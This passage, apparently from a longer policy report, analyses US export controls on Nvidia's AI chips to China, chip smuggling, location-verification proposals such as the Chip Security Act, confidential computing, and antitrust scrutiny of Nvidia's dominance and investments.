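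Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, his first acknowledgement of the problem according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips or broken the export rules. Congress was considering further controls, including a bill to require location checks on chips. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not agree to testify on 17 December.

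### Effects on China's computing capacity and Nvidia's sales

Epoch AI reports that China had just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time and was smaller than that of any of the leading American cloud companies. Export controls probably contributed, but American companies were also spending enormous sums on data centres, so China's share might have fallen even without the controls.

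Smuggling makes China's true share higher. Grunewald and Fist estimate that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled in 2024. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's speed, so these chips would equal about 30,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the mix, or 3 to 10% of the capacity that Chinese companies were known to own at the end of 2025. Epoch AI cites reports that smuggling continued in 2025, with shipments worth several billion dollars or more, which is at least tens of thousands of chips, but it thinks smuggling is unlikely to account for the millions of chips needed to come close to the American companies. Even 500,000 smuggled H100s would have left China's share below 8%.

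The 5% also excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The controls therefore limit how much computing power Chinese developers own more than how much they can use, although the November 2026 rule may narrow the difference.

The loss of the Chinese market has been large relative to Nvidia's revenue. In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and the other destinations affected by the controls had been providing 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. In its latest quarter, licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion, or about 2% of data-centre revenue. A fifth would have been about $21.5 billion. Nvidia lost less than the difference, because other customers were waiting for chips and it could sell them much of the output that China did not take. The charge for unsold H20s is a clearer loss, since few customers elsewhere wanted such a slow chip.

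Huawei overtook Nvidia in China in 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after the H20 restriction. This shows that the controls changed whom Chinese companies bought from, but it is weaker evidence that Huawei's chips had caught up with Nvidia's.

### Do controls hold China back or build up its designers?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Smugglers and intermediaries get around the controls, and developers can make models more efficient instead of using more chips. The paper's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. The paper also argues that countries can gain a great deal from using smaller models widely, which takes less computing power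 than training the largest ones.

DeepSeek's success shows the mistake in the 2022 rule more than it shows what a developer can do under strict controls. The company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which were legal when Nvidia sold them and had the H100's full arithmetic speed. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

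More efficient algorithms also help American developers, who have far more chips to run them on. Efficiency gains can therefore defeat a control meant to keep China below a fixed level of AI ability, but not one meant to keep it behind the United States.

Huang has argued for years that American companies should compete in China, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the market was "a disservice to our country". Nvidia would earn much of the revenue at stake, but his argument has some support. When Chinese engineers rewrite software for Huawei's chips, they make it easier for others to switch, and that work will remain if the United States lifts its controls. Chinese companies that lose access to Nvidia's chips also turn to Chinese designers whose chips they might otherwise have refused to try.

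In 2026 the US government allowed sales to China of a chip nearly seven times as fast as the H20, but Beijing limited purchases to protect its own designers. This counts against the idea that American sales would keep China dependent on American chips. China had been funding a domestic chip industry since well before 2022, so it would probably have tried to replace Nvidia eventually even without the controls. The controls have made this more urgent and given private companies such as ByteDance and Tencent their own reasons to support it.

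How much Huawei gains from a lost Nvidia sale depends on whether it can make more chips. While SMIC's output limits Huawei's production, an extra customer can raise Huawei's prices and profits but not the number of accelerators it delivers that year. Restricting Nvidia then reduces China's total computing power by nearly the full amount of the lost sale. If SMIC can expand quickly, Huawei can replace more of those sales, so the restriction holds China back less while also strengthening Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. The case for restricting Nvidia's sales therefore depends heavily on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory.

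## Location checks, sales records and security features in chips

Export licences let a government decide which chips leave the country. After that, officials depend mostly on exporters' paperwork to know where the chips are. A government can also ask designers to record who owns each chip, find out more about buyers, and make chips that can show their location. These measures give a government more information and help it enforce its rules, but they do not stop sales by themselves.

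### How a chip can show roughly where it is

Each of Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs holds a unique secret cryptographic key. To check where a chip is, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The signature proves which chip answered, and nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time. The landmark also times the exchange to work out the farthest away the chip could be.

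Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, works through the case of a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip's greatest possible distance from Osaka is

$$4.665\times200=933\text{ km}.$$

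No part of China is that close to Osaka, so the chip cannot be in China. If the owner resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time would rise to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 kilometres. A circle of that radius around Osaka includes much of China, but also all of Japan. The slow reply therefore wouldn't prove that the chip had moved, though it would give officials a reason to investigate.

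Slow replies are weak evidence that a chip is far away, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS gives an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, about the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. In half that time a signal could travel 35,600 kilometres, which is farther than the distance between any two places on Earth. Landmarks must therefore be near the chips and well connected to them.

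Even a good network of landmarks gives only a rough position. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the data centres just across the Malaysian border. Satellite positioning is more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that it is easier to falsify and its signals often can't get through data centre walls.

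The timing check is cheap for a company of Nvidia's size. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware (the basic software built into a chip) would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes. But the check works only once a chip is installed and online, so it can't track chips while they are being shipped.

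CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks supporters have given too little attention to the method's shortcomings. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, though they also want inspections to back it up and accept that a capable opponent could evade it. Both studies treat location checks as a way to decide where to inspect.

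### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a check of this kind for advanced chips sold abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia's chips to China.

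According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the committee's version of the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism need not be in the chip, because the department could accept regular inspections or signed statements from companies instead of timed replies. Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill's aim, argues that regular inspections are too predictable and that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

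In July 2026 senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, endorsed the measures on 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that all three were in the House's final version of the defence bill. Congress had not yet passed it but was expected to within days. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so location checks may come with a stricter ban.

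Supporters argue that location checks would allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* contends that without them officials must either restrict sales to whole regions or accept large-scale smuggling. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose a method. GeoComply, which sells location technology, also supports the idea and could profit from it.

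The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia put nothing in writing and Foster has an interest in the bill's success, so Nvidia's tracking software is better evidence that the method is feasible.

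Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a stronger objection, that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU can be in Singapore, where its owner registered it, and still run work for a Chinese company that rents it. Location checks help enforce limits on who holds chips but not the November 2026 limits on remote use.

### Nvidia's location software

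On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the Bureau of Industry and Security can audit them. The software combines data from the servers with measurements of how long they take to reply.

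EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is at most a percent or two of the seven million recent GPUs that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. The new requirement will increase that coverage, but Nvidia gave no start date, and the requirement excludes the hyperscalers and all American neoclouds.

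Nvidia can impose this rule without a new law because neoclouds have few other places to buy chips. It reportedly also asks them who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Nvidia can reportedly take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. If it had many strong competitors, it would risk losing orders by asking for so much.

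But a government that relies on such a policy depends on the designer's goodwill. Nvidia could relax its terms when chips become plentiful, and it loses revenue if its software shows that a large customer is a smuggler. CSET recommends that an independent organisation, certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, run the landmarks and the servers that collect their reports.

### China's summons of Nvidia

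On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims by American experts that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

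Nvidia denied it and argued publicly against building backdoors or "kill switches" into any GPU. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that timed replies need neither. The landmark can detect that a chip exists and roughly where it is, but the data the chip is processing stays private. The chip's owner can also refuse to answer.

China would have more reason for concern about a stronger version of the technology. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could work out their own location and restrict themselves in a country under export controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund maintains that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" such features, but the passage it quotes only prevents officials from reading the Act as requiring them. A designer could still add one voluntarily,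 and a foreign buyer would have no easy way to check.

It is hard to know how much the summons reflected a real security concern, because the accusation also helped the Chinese government steer buyers towards domestic chips. Even so, the episode shows that a designer can lose sales over talk of tracking in Washington before any tracking exists. In July 2026 the Chinese government denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

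American allies may have similar doubts, but their companies could not easily switch to Huawei while its chips are scarce.

### Registers of chips and duties to know the customer

A chip's location is far more useful if officials know where the chip should be. IAPS describes a register that lists each chip's serial number, its buyer and the place where the buyer installed it. Officials could then check whether a particular chip is within range of, for example, Kuala Lumpur, which is easier than locating it with no prior information. They could also notice a chip that never responds to location checks, whereas without a register they couldn't tell a smuggled chip that stays offline from one in a warehouse.

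The register is hard to keep accurate after the first sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, then a few large distributors, then many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current American rules Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it knows the reseller plans to divert the chips. Nvidia must ask questions when it sees warning signs, and it may not avoid learning the answers. CSET proposes making a single organisation responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands.

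Officials could test a register by asking owners to send back randomly chosen chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to dispatch each one to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Suppose a company has secretly moved a tenth of its chips to another country and can't retrieve them in time. If officials request 20 chips, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is

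$$1-0.9^{20}\approx88\%.$$

Owners would lose little computing time, because data centres already replace faulty GPUs. One study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them each year. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald would start with a few high-risk countries.

Know-your-customer requirements apply before the sale. Exporters already collect a buyer's name, address and accounts. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, they would also have to identify the buyer's ultimate owners in high-risk cases, compare them with government lists and check that the order fits the buyer's business. For example, an exporter would question an order for thousands of GPUs from a small biology laboratory.

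Foundries, like chip sellers, need such checks. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Rules now require foundries to report quarterly to the US government on some of the designers whose chips they make.

For cloud companies, Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing each customer has used. The estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reached and the time. For 1,000 H100s that ran for 30 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, it gives

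$$1{,}000\times(989.5\times10^{12})\times0.4\times(2.592\times10^{6}\text{ s})\approx1.0\times10^{24}\text{ operations}.$$

An auditor could compare that total with a legal limit, but a customer who rents from three providers would appear in three separate accounts, so the providers would have to share customer information with one another.

The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings, which are their own judgements and not the results of tests.

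| Measure | What it can show | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | Roughly where a working chip is | High | Low |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | High | High |
| Random return requests | Whether the owner still has its chips nearby | High | Medium |
| Customer checks | Who is buying | Medium | Low |
| Audits of cloud use | How much computing a customer received | Medium | Medium |
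| Export document checks | Where a seller said the chips were going | Low | Low |

Supporters like these record-keeping measures because they need no new chips. The main burden falls on sellers and cloud companies, which would have to hire staff or auditors and hand over commercially sensitive information. The Bureau of Industry and Security is short of staff and modern technology, even with the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it in 2027. Private companies would therefore do most of the checking, and they have a motive to overlook problems with a good customer. Nvidia's reported demand for customer lists also raises a privacy problem, because neoclouds have to reveal their customers to their own supplier. A public register might avoid this.

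### How far one designer's firmware reaches

If Nvidia adds location checks to its firmware, nearly every new merchant accelerator outside China can have them. AMD could cover most of the rest, since IAPS expects that AMD's chips also have suitable security modules. If the market were split evenly among ten designers, officials would have to approve ten systems, and smugglers could concentrate on the weakest. Market concentration makes location checks easier to introduce, but a flaw in Nvidia's system would affect almost all the chips.

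Custom chips need separate arrangements. Google and Amazon keep most of theirs in their own data centres, so they already know where the chips are. Officials would learn more from an independent count than from a timed reply. A July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act made an allowance for American companies that keep continuous, secure control of their chips by accepting regular statements from them (U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025)).

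That arrangement fits a TPU in Google's own building better than one that Broadcom sells to Anthropic. For a TPU sold that way, a rule would have to name the company responsible for its location. An American customer such as Anthropic could make the statement itself. If Google began to sell TPUs widely abroad, it would need a system much like Nvidia's.

Chips already in use are harder to cover. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's location feature was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. Researchers have shown a basic version on the H100, so the previous generation could probably get the feature through an update. But owners would have to install it, and smugglers have no reason to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that some chips, including H100s, appear to have protection against reinstalling old firmware, but that this protection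 is probably too weak for verifying an international agreement. Such an agreement could therefore require new chips. Major design changes take two to three years, according to Transformer, so designers would need to start well before the agreement takes effect.

### Protected execution and the role of Intel and AMD

Some proposals for AI governance require knowing what a chip is doing, which location checks cannot show. For example, a regulator might test a model and later want proof that the company still runs the same model for its customers. Modern processors can supply part of that proof through protected execution, which the industry calls confidential computing. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

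Both features run a customer's software in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the server. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the server's other software from reading or changing it. The CPU also calculates a digest, a short string of digits that depends on every bit of the software it loaded, and signs the digest with a key that Intel or AMD vouches for. Anyone who knows the correct digest can then check remotely that the software is the version they expect. Cloud customers wanted this so they could process private data on machines they did not own.

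The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU with a matching protected mode, and it can sign a report that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. But a program on the CPU loads the model and tells the GPU what to calculate, so the GPU's report alone doesn't show which program that was. A proof of what the accelerator ran therefore combines several steps:

1. The CPU starts the protected virtual machine and signs a digest of its software.
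2. That software checks the GPU's signed report and opens an encrypted connection to it.
3. The software calculates a digest of the model's weights and loads them onto the GPU.
4. The regulator checks the signatures and compares the digests with those from its earlier test.

If the company had changed even one weight, the digest would be different. In an ordinary server with H100s, the proof fails unless the host CPU has Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, so this use of Nvidia's accelerators depends on those two companies' CPUs. Google's Private AI Compute, a service announced in November 2025 that processes users' private data on TPUs, also relies on protected environments in AMD's CPUs.

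Nvidia's own CPUs are reducing this dependence. Grace, the Arm processor in its Blackwell NVL72 racks, has no equivalent protected virtual machines, so those racks cannot produce the whole chain of evidence. Grace's successor, Vera, has them, and Nvidia presents the Vera Rubin NVL72 as its first rack to protect data across the CPUs, the GPUs and the connections between them. In those racks, Nvidia can vouch for every step without Intel or AMD. But many other Nvidia servers still use x86 processors, and installed machines keep the CPUs they have, so Intel and AMD will remain necessary for years, though for a shrinking share of new capacity.

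Protected execution has two important limits as a tool of governance. First, a company can prove what some of its chips ran without disclosing what the others ran, so a regulator also needs a reliable count of all the company's chips. Second, Intel and AMD built these features mainly to protect a customer from other software on the server, and they exclude some kinds of physical tampering from the protection they claim. The company a regulator is checking may own the building and be able to open the servers, so inspections or stronger hardware would be needed to guard against such tampering.

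A foreign government would also have to trust Intel, AMD and Nvidia, the American companies whose keys sign the reports. In October 2024, an industry group backed by the Chinese government called for a security review of Intel's products and accused the company of building backdoors into them. China would probably want a way to examine the chips itself before it accepted a signature from any of these companies as proof that an American developer was keeping an agreement.

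## Competition law and dependence on one dominant designer

A government that tracks AI chips through Nvidia's firmware or sales records can cover a large share of them because Nvidia sells so many. Competition authorities treat the same dominance as a problem, since it may let Nvidia charge more and keep rivals out. They would prefer several strong designers, but location checks on exported chips would be simpler to arrange with one.

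The EU's antitrust chief said in September 2026 that competition between AI companies reduces risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). France hosted a G7 summit on competition in the key inputs to AI on 4 December (Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the OECD found that no authority had yet completed an enforcement action directly concerning AI infrastructure. An older case about CPUs is the best guide to how such an action might go.

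### The European case against Intel

In May 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its dominance in x86 processors. It objected mainly to rebates that Intel gave PC makers such as Dell, HP and Lenovo for buying all or nearly all of their processors from Intel. Such rebates lower prices but can still harm competition. The OECD explains that a small rival can compete for only part of each customer's order, but has to compensate the customer for losing the rebate on the rest.

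Suppose a PC maker buys 100 processors at a list price of $100, and at least 70 must be Intel's because its own customers ask for them. Intel offers 10% off everything if the maker buys nothing from AMD, which brings the total to $9,000. To win the other 30, AMD has to offer a price *p* that keeps the total at or below $9,000:

$$70\times\$100+30p\le\$9{,}000\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p\le\$66.67$$

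AMD has to charge a third less than list price to match a 10% rebate. If it could compete for only 10 of the 100 processors, it would have to give those 10 away.

The Commission therefore had to estimate how much of each customer's business AMD could realistically win. The EU's General Court found errors in its analysis and annulled the fine in 2022, and the EU's highest court upheld that judgment in October 2024, more than 15 years after the Commission's decision. A smaller part of the case survived, concerning Intel's payments to PC makers to delay or cancel products containing AMD's chips. The Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for these payments in 2023, which the General Court cut to about €237 million in December 2025.

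AMD got a result sooner with its own lawsuit against Intel. Besides the $1.25 billion payment and the patent licence, the November 2009 settlement required Intel to stop paying customers for exclusivity or for delaying AMD's products. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then brought its own case, which it settled in 2010 with further limits on Intel's conduct but no fine. Even so, AMD's position in servers did not begin to recover until 2017.

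Nvidia now releases a new chip every year, so a case as long as Intel's would span more than a dozen chip generations. The rival that the case was meant to protect might leave the market before the final judgment.

### Nvidia's purchases of Mellanox and Arm

Merger control can work faster because it can stop a deal before it closes. In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from the Japanese investor SoftBank for $40 billion. Many of Arm's licensees compete with Nvidia, and authorities feared that Nvidia would restrict these rivals' access to Arm's designs or make its own products work better with Arm's designs. The FTC sued to block the purchase in December 2021, while British and EU authorities were investigating it. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022.

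If Nvidia had acquired Arm, it would have controlled the licences behind Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's server processors. Officials could then have regulated most accelerators and the main alternative to x86 through a single company, but that company would also have been much harder to defy.

Authorities disagreed about Nvidia's earlier purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. According to the OECD, the European Commission approved it without conditions in December 2019, after concluding that any attempt to use Mellanox's products against rivals would affect only a small part of the GPU market. China's market regulator thought Nvidia might tie its GPUs to Mellanox's equipment, and approved the deal in April 2020 only with conditions. Nvidia now sells racks that combine GPUs and networking equipment, so the Chinese concern looks well founded, although many customers may prefer a complete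 system.

### Where the investigations of Nvidia stand

A company's dominant position is not illegal in itself. An authority has to show that the company abused it or, in American law, gained or kept a monopoly by improper means. The OECD thinks several suppliers of AI infrastructure would probably meet the test for dominance. It suggests that authorities consider each firm's share of future orders, because last year's sales may be out of date.

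| Authority | Main subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | Nvidia's deals, stakes and treatment of buyers | Open, with no charges |
| European Commission | Merger reviews and informal questions | No formal antitrust case apparent |
| France's Autorité de la concurrence | Nvidia's conduct in AI chips | Nearly complete in July, still open in October |
| China's market regulator | Competition law and the Mellanox conditions | Preliminary finding of a breach, no final decision |

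The American investigation began under President Biden. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured buyers. The Justice Department is also asking whether owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia control over a main route by which AI models reach users. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

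The department is reportedly also examining Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, a start-up that designed chips for running trained models. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company, and officials want to know whether it chose that structure to avoid a merger review. Nvidia describes the licence in its accounts as non-exclusive, so Groq can license the same technology to others. But Groq is unlikely to compete strongly with Nvidia after losing its leaders.

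Nvidia declined to comment on the Hugging Face inquiry. In response to reports of the wider investigation in 2024, it had said that it won on merit and that customers could choose whichever product suited them best.

French investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. In 2024, the French competition authority published a study that warned of the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The authority's head of investigations said in July 2026 that the case was almost finished, but gave no date for a ruling. French law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, so the theoretical maximum for Nvidia is more than $20 billion. An order to change how Nvidia sells its chips could matter more than a fine.

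China's investigation is the most closely tied to export controls. The regulator announced it in December 2024, a week after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and reached a preliminary finding against Nvidia nine months later (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*). The Mellanox conditions require Nvidia to supply Chinese customers on fair and equal terms, while American law stops it from selling them its best chips. Nvidia has said in filings that the findings concern its compliance with the American rules. If that is right, Nvidia cannot satisfy both governments, and any designer the United States uses to restrict China risks the same kind of case.

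Two of the seven Mellanox conditions are secret. On 2 December 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Nvidia had agreed to keep critical technology outside the United States to win China's approval. He cited a private interview with Nvidia's general counsel, but did not identify the technology or say whether the promise still applied. Nvidia declined to comment.

### Stakes in rivals and customers

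In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares at $23.28 each, about 4% of the company. As part of the deal, Intel would design x86 CPUs for Nvidia's AI systems and PC chips that combine Intel's CPU cores with Nvidia's graphics. The FTC cleared the investment that December. Nvidia also sells its own Arm CPUs, so it now owns part of a competitor.

Economists can adjust the concentration index (HHI) for a passive stake by adding the size of the stake multiplied by both firms' market shares. Take Intel's share of server processors as 53% and Nvidia's as 5%, as in the earlier estimate that divided the Arm share equally:

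$$0.04\times53\times5\approx11\text{ points}$$

A full merger would add 2 × 53 × 5 = 530 points. The stake alone hardly matters on an index of about 3,640. The joint products could matter more, because they give Intel a reason to help Nvidia's systems succeed and perhaps to compete less hard in accelerators. But Intel had very little accelerator business to give up, and the new CPUs could win back some servers that would otherwise use Nvidia's own processors.

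SoftBank, which owns most of Arm, put $2 billion into Intel in August 2025. The US government became a much larger shareholder the same month, when it took 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, paid from grants Intel had already been promised or awarded. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with it on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories, which suggests the government cared more about manufacturing than about Intel's chip designs.

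That stake gives the government a financial interest in a company whose exports it licenses. Intel's shares may rise if officials approve more of its sales to China or hinder AMD. This conflict of interest is a problem even if officials never act on it, because AMD and foreign governments may doubt their neutrality.

Nvidia's investments in its customers are far larger than its original investment in Intel. At the end of July 2026 it held about $48 billion of shares and similar rights in listed companies and another $48 billion of unlisted shares, according to its accounts. The unlisted holdings had been worth $3.8 billion a year earlier. Nvidia had committed a further $25 billion to AI developers, companies that finance data centres and other private firms. It had also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of data-centre leases for cloud companies that use its chips.

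Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a cloud company that spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the chips cost $250 million to make, so Nvidia has in effect paid $250 million for $1 billion of shares. AMD, with a gross margin of 54%, would have to pay $460 million for the same shares. Nvidia can therefore finance customers more cheaply than AMD can.

This calculation works only if Nvidia could not have sold the chips to someone else. In 2026 it had other buyers waiting, so its investments probably affected who got chips more than how many it sold. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's financing of neoclouds may expose it to an antitrust case.

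Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that it did not rely on financing its customers to increase revenue. Its investments have grown much larger since then. In the six months to July 2026, it added a net $31 billion to its unlisted holdings, equal to about 17% of its $177.8 billion in reported revenue for the period. Some of those holdings are in companies that buy no chips, so the share of revenue that depends on these investments is unknown.

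These ties have not reduced the number of firms that can design an advanced chip, and Nvidia's 4% stake in Intel does not let it direct the company. But fewer of those firms now have a straightforward interest in taking business from Nvidia. The largest customers take money from several suppliers, so each supplier's investment has less influence over what they buy. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon have all invested in Anthropic, which still buys or rents chips from each of them.

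### Lobbying on export rules

Nvidia also tries to change the rules that governments apply through it. In January 2025 it publicly attacked the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced. Huang met President Trump in July 2025, days before the government said it would allow H20 sales to China again. Later that year Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make designers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China, saying it never deprived American customers to serve other countries. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence act.

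It is hard to tell how much of this Nvidia caused, because White House officials also opposed the GAIN AI Act and many in the administration already wanted the world to use American chips. Nvidia can win delays and exceptions, but it cannot rely on support from Congress. The January 2026 rule on the H200 later included a protection for American buyers similar to the one in the Act, and in December 2026 the House put three bills that restrict chip exports or require location checks into its final defence bill.

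Bloomberg Television reported in November that Nvidia's efforts to loosen controls on chip sales to China were under scrutiny, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia faces board probe amid scrutiny of China chip sales lobbying* (2026). Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that senior Democrats in Congress began investigating the Trump administration's dealings with Nvidia the same month.

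A company has a strong reason to fight a rule that affects it more than any other company. Nvidia also knows more than officials do about what its chips can do and where they go, and a government with no comparable supplier to ask has trouble checking what Nvidia says.

### Deciding who gets scarce chips

When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia decides which customers wait. If the rest of the industry triples its computing capacity each year, that capacity grows by about 73% in six months, so a developer whose order arrives six months late falls well behind even if it pays the same price. Nvidia already has much of the influence over allocation that Sastry and colleagues think governments could gain.

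Huang said in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that were not ready. Holding chips back from unready data centres is sensible, since they would sit idle there. But Nvidia publishes no rule that outsiders could use to check whether it allocates chips fairly.

Jonathan Ross, then chief executive of Groq, said the same month that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learnt they were talking to a competitor. Ross, who later joined Nvidia through the Groq deal, was selling competing chips at the time, and customers' fear does not prove that Nvidia retaliated. But the fear alone may lead customers to avoid AMD, even if Nvidia never threatens them.

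Nvidia's largest buyers also have some power over Nvidia. Five direct customers, which can include server makers as well as cloud companies, owed 70% of the money due to Nvidia in July 2026. Losing one of them would seriously hurt its business. A small cloud company waiting for a few thousand GPUs doesn't have this power.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has led it since, apart from a short break in November 2026. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that he resigned amid allegations of extramarital affairs, one of them with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. PBS News reported in December 2026 that Huang disputes that she was a Chinese asset.

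On 22 November President Trump called for Huang's return, and Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him the next day. Nvidia said the board had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Orton reports that Trump, citing the attorney general, said officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

Nvidia responded to concerns about oversight by changing its own controls. A committee of independent directors is still investigating the reported foreign intelligence effort against Huang, who has promised to cooperate. Another committee now oversees export compliance and national security risks, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer.

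Nvidia kept operating without Huang under Colette Kress, its finance chief, who reported the quarterly results and announced the halt in H200 shipments to China. This is some evidence that the supply of chips does not depend on one person in the short run. The company's relations with governments depend on Huang much more, because he has often dealt directly with Trump.

The affair also showed how closely Washington watches who runs American chip designers. In August 2025 Trump had demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over past investments in China. Two weeks later Tan was still in charge and the government was about to own a tenth of the company. Such pressure can influence a designer without any new law, but officials can use it for purposes unrelated to AI safety, and a later president can reverse it.

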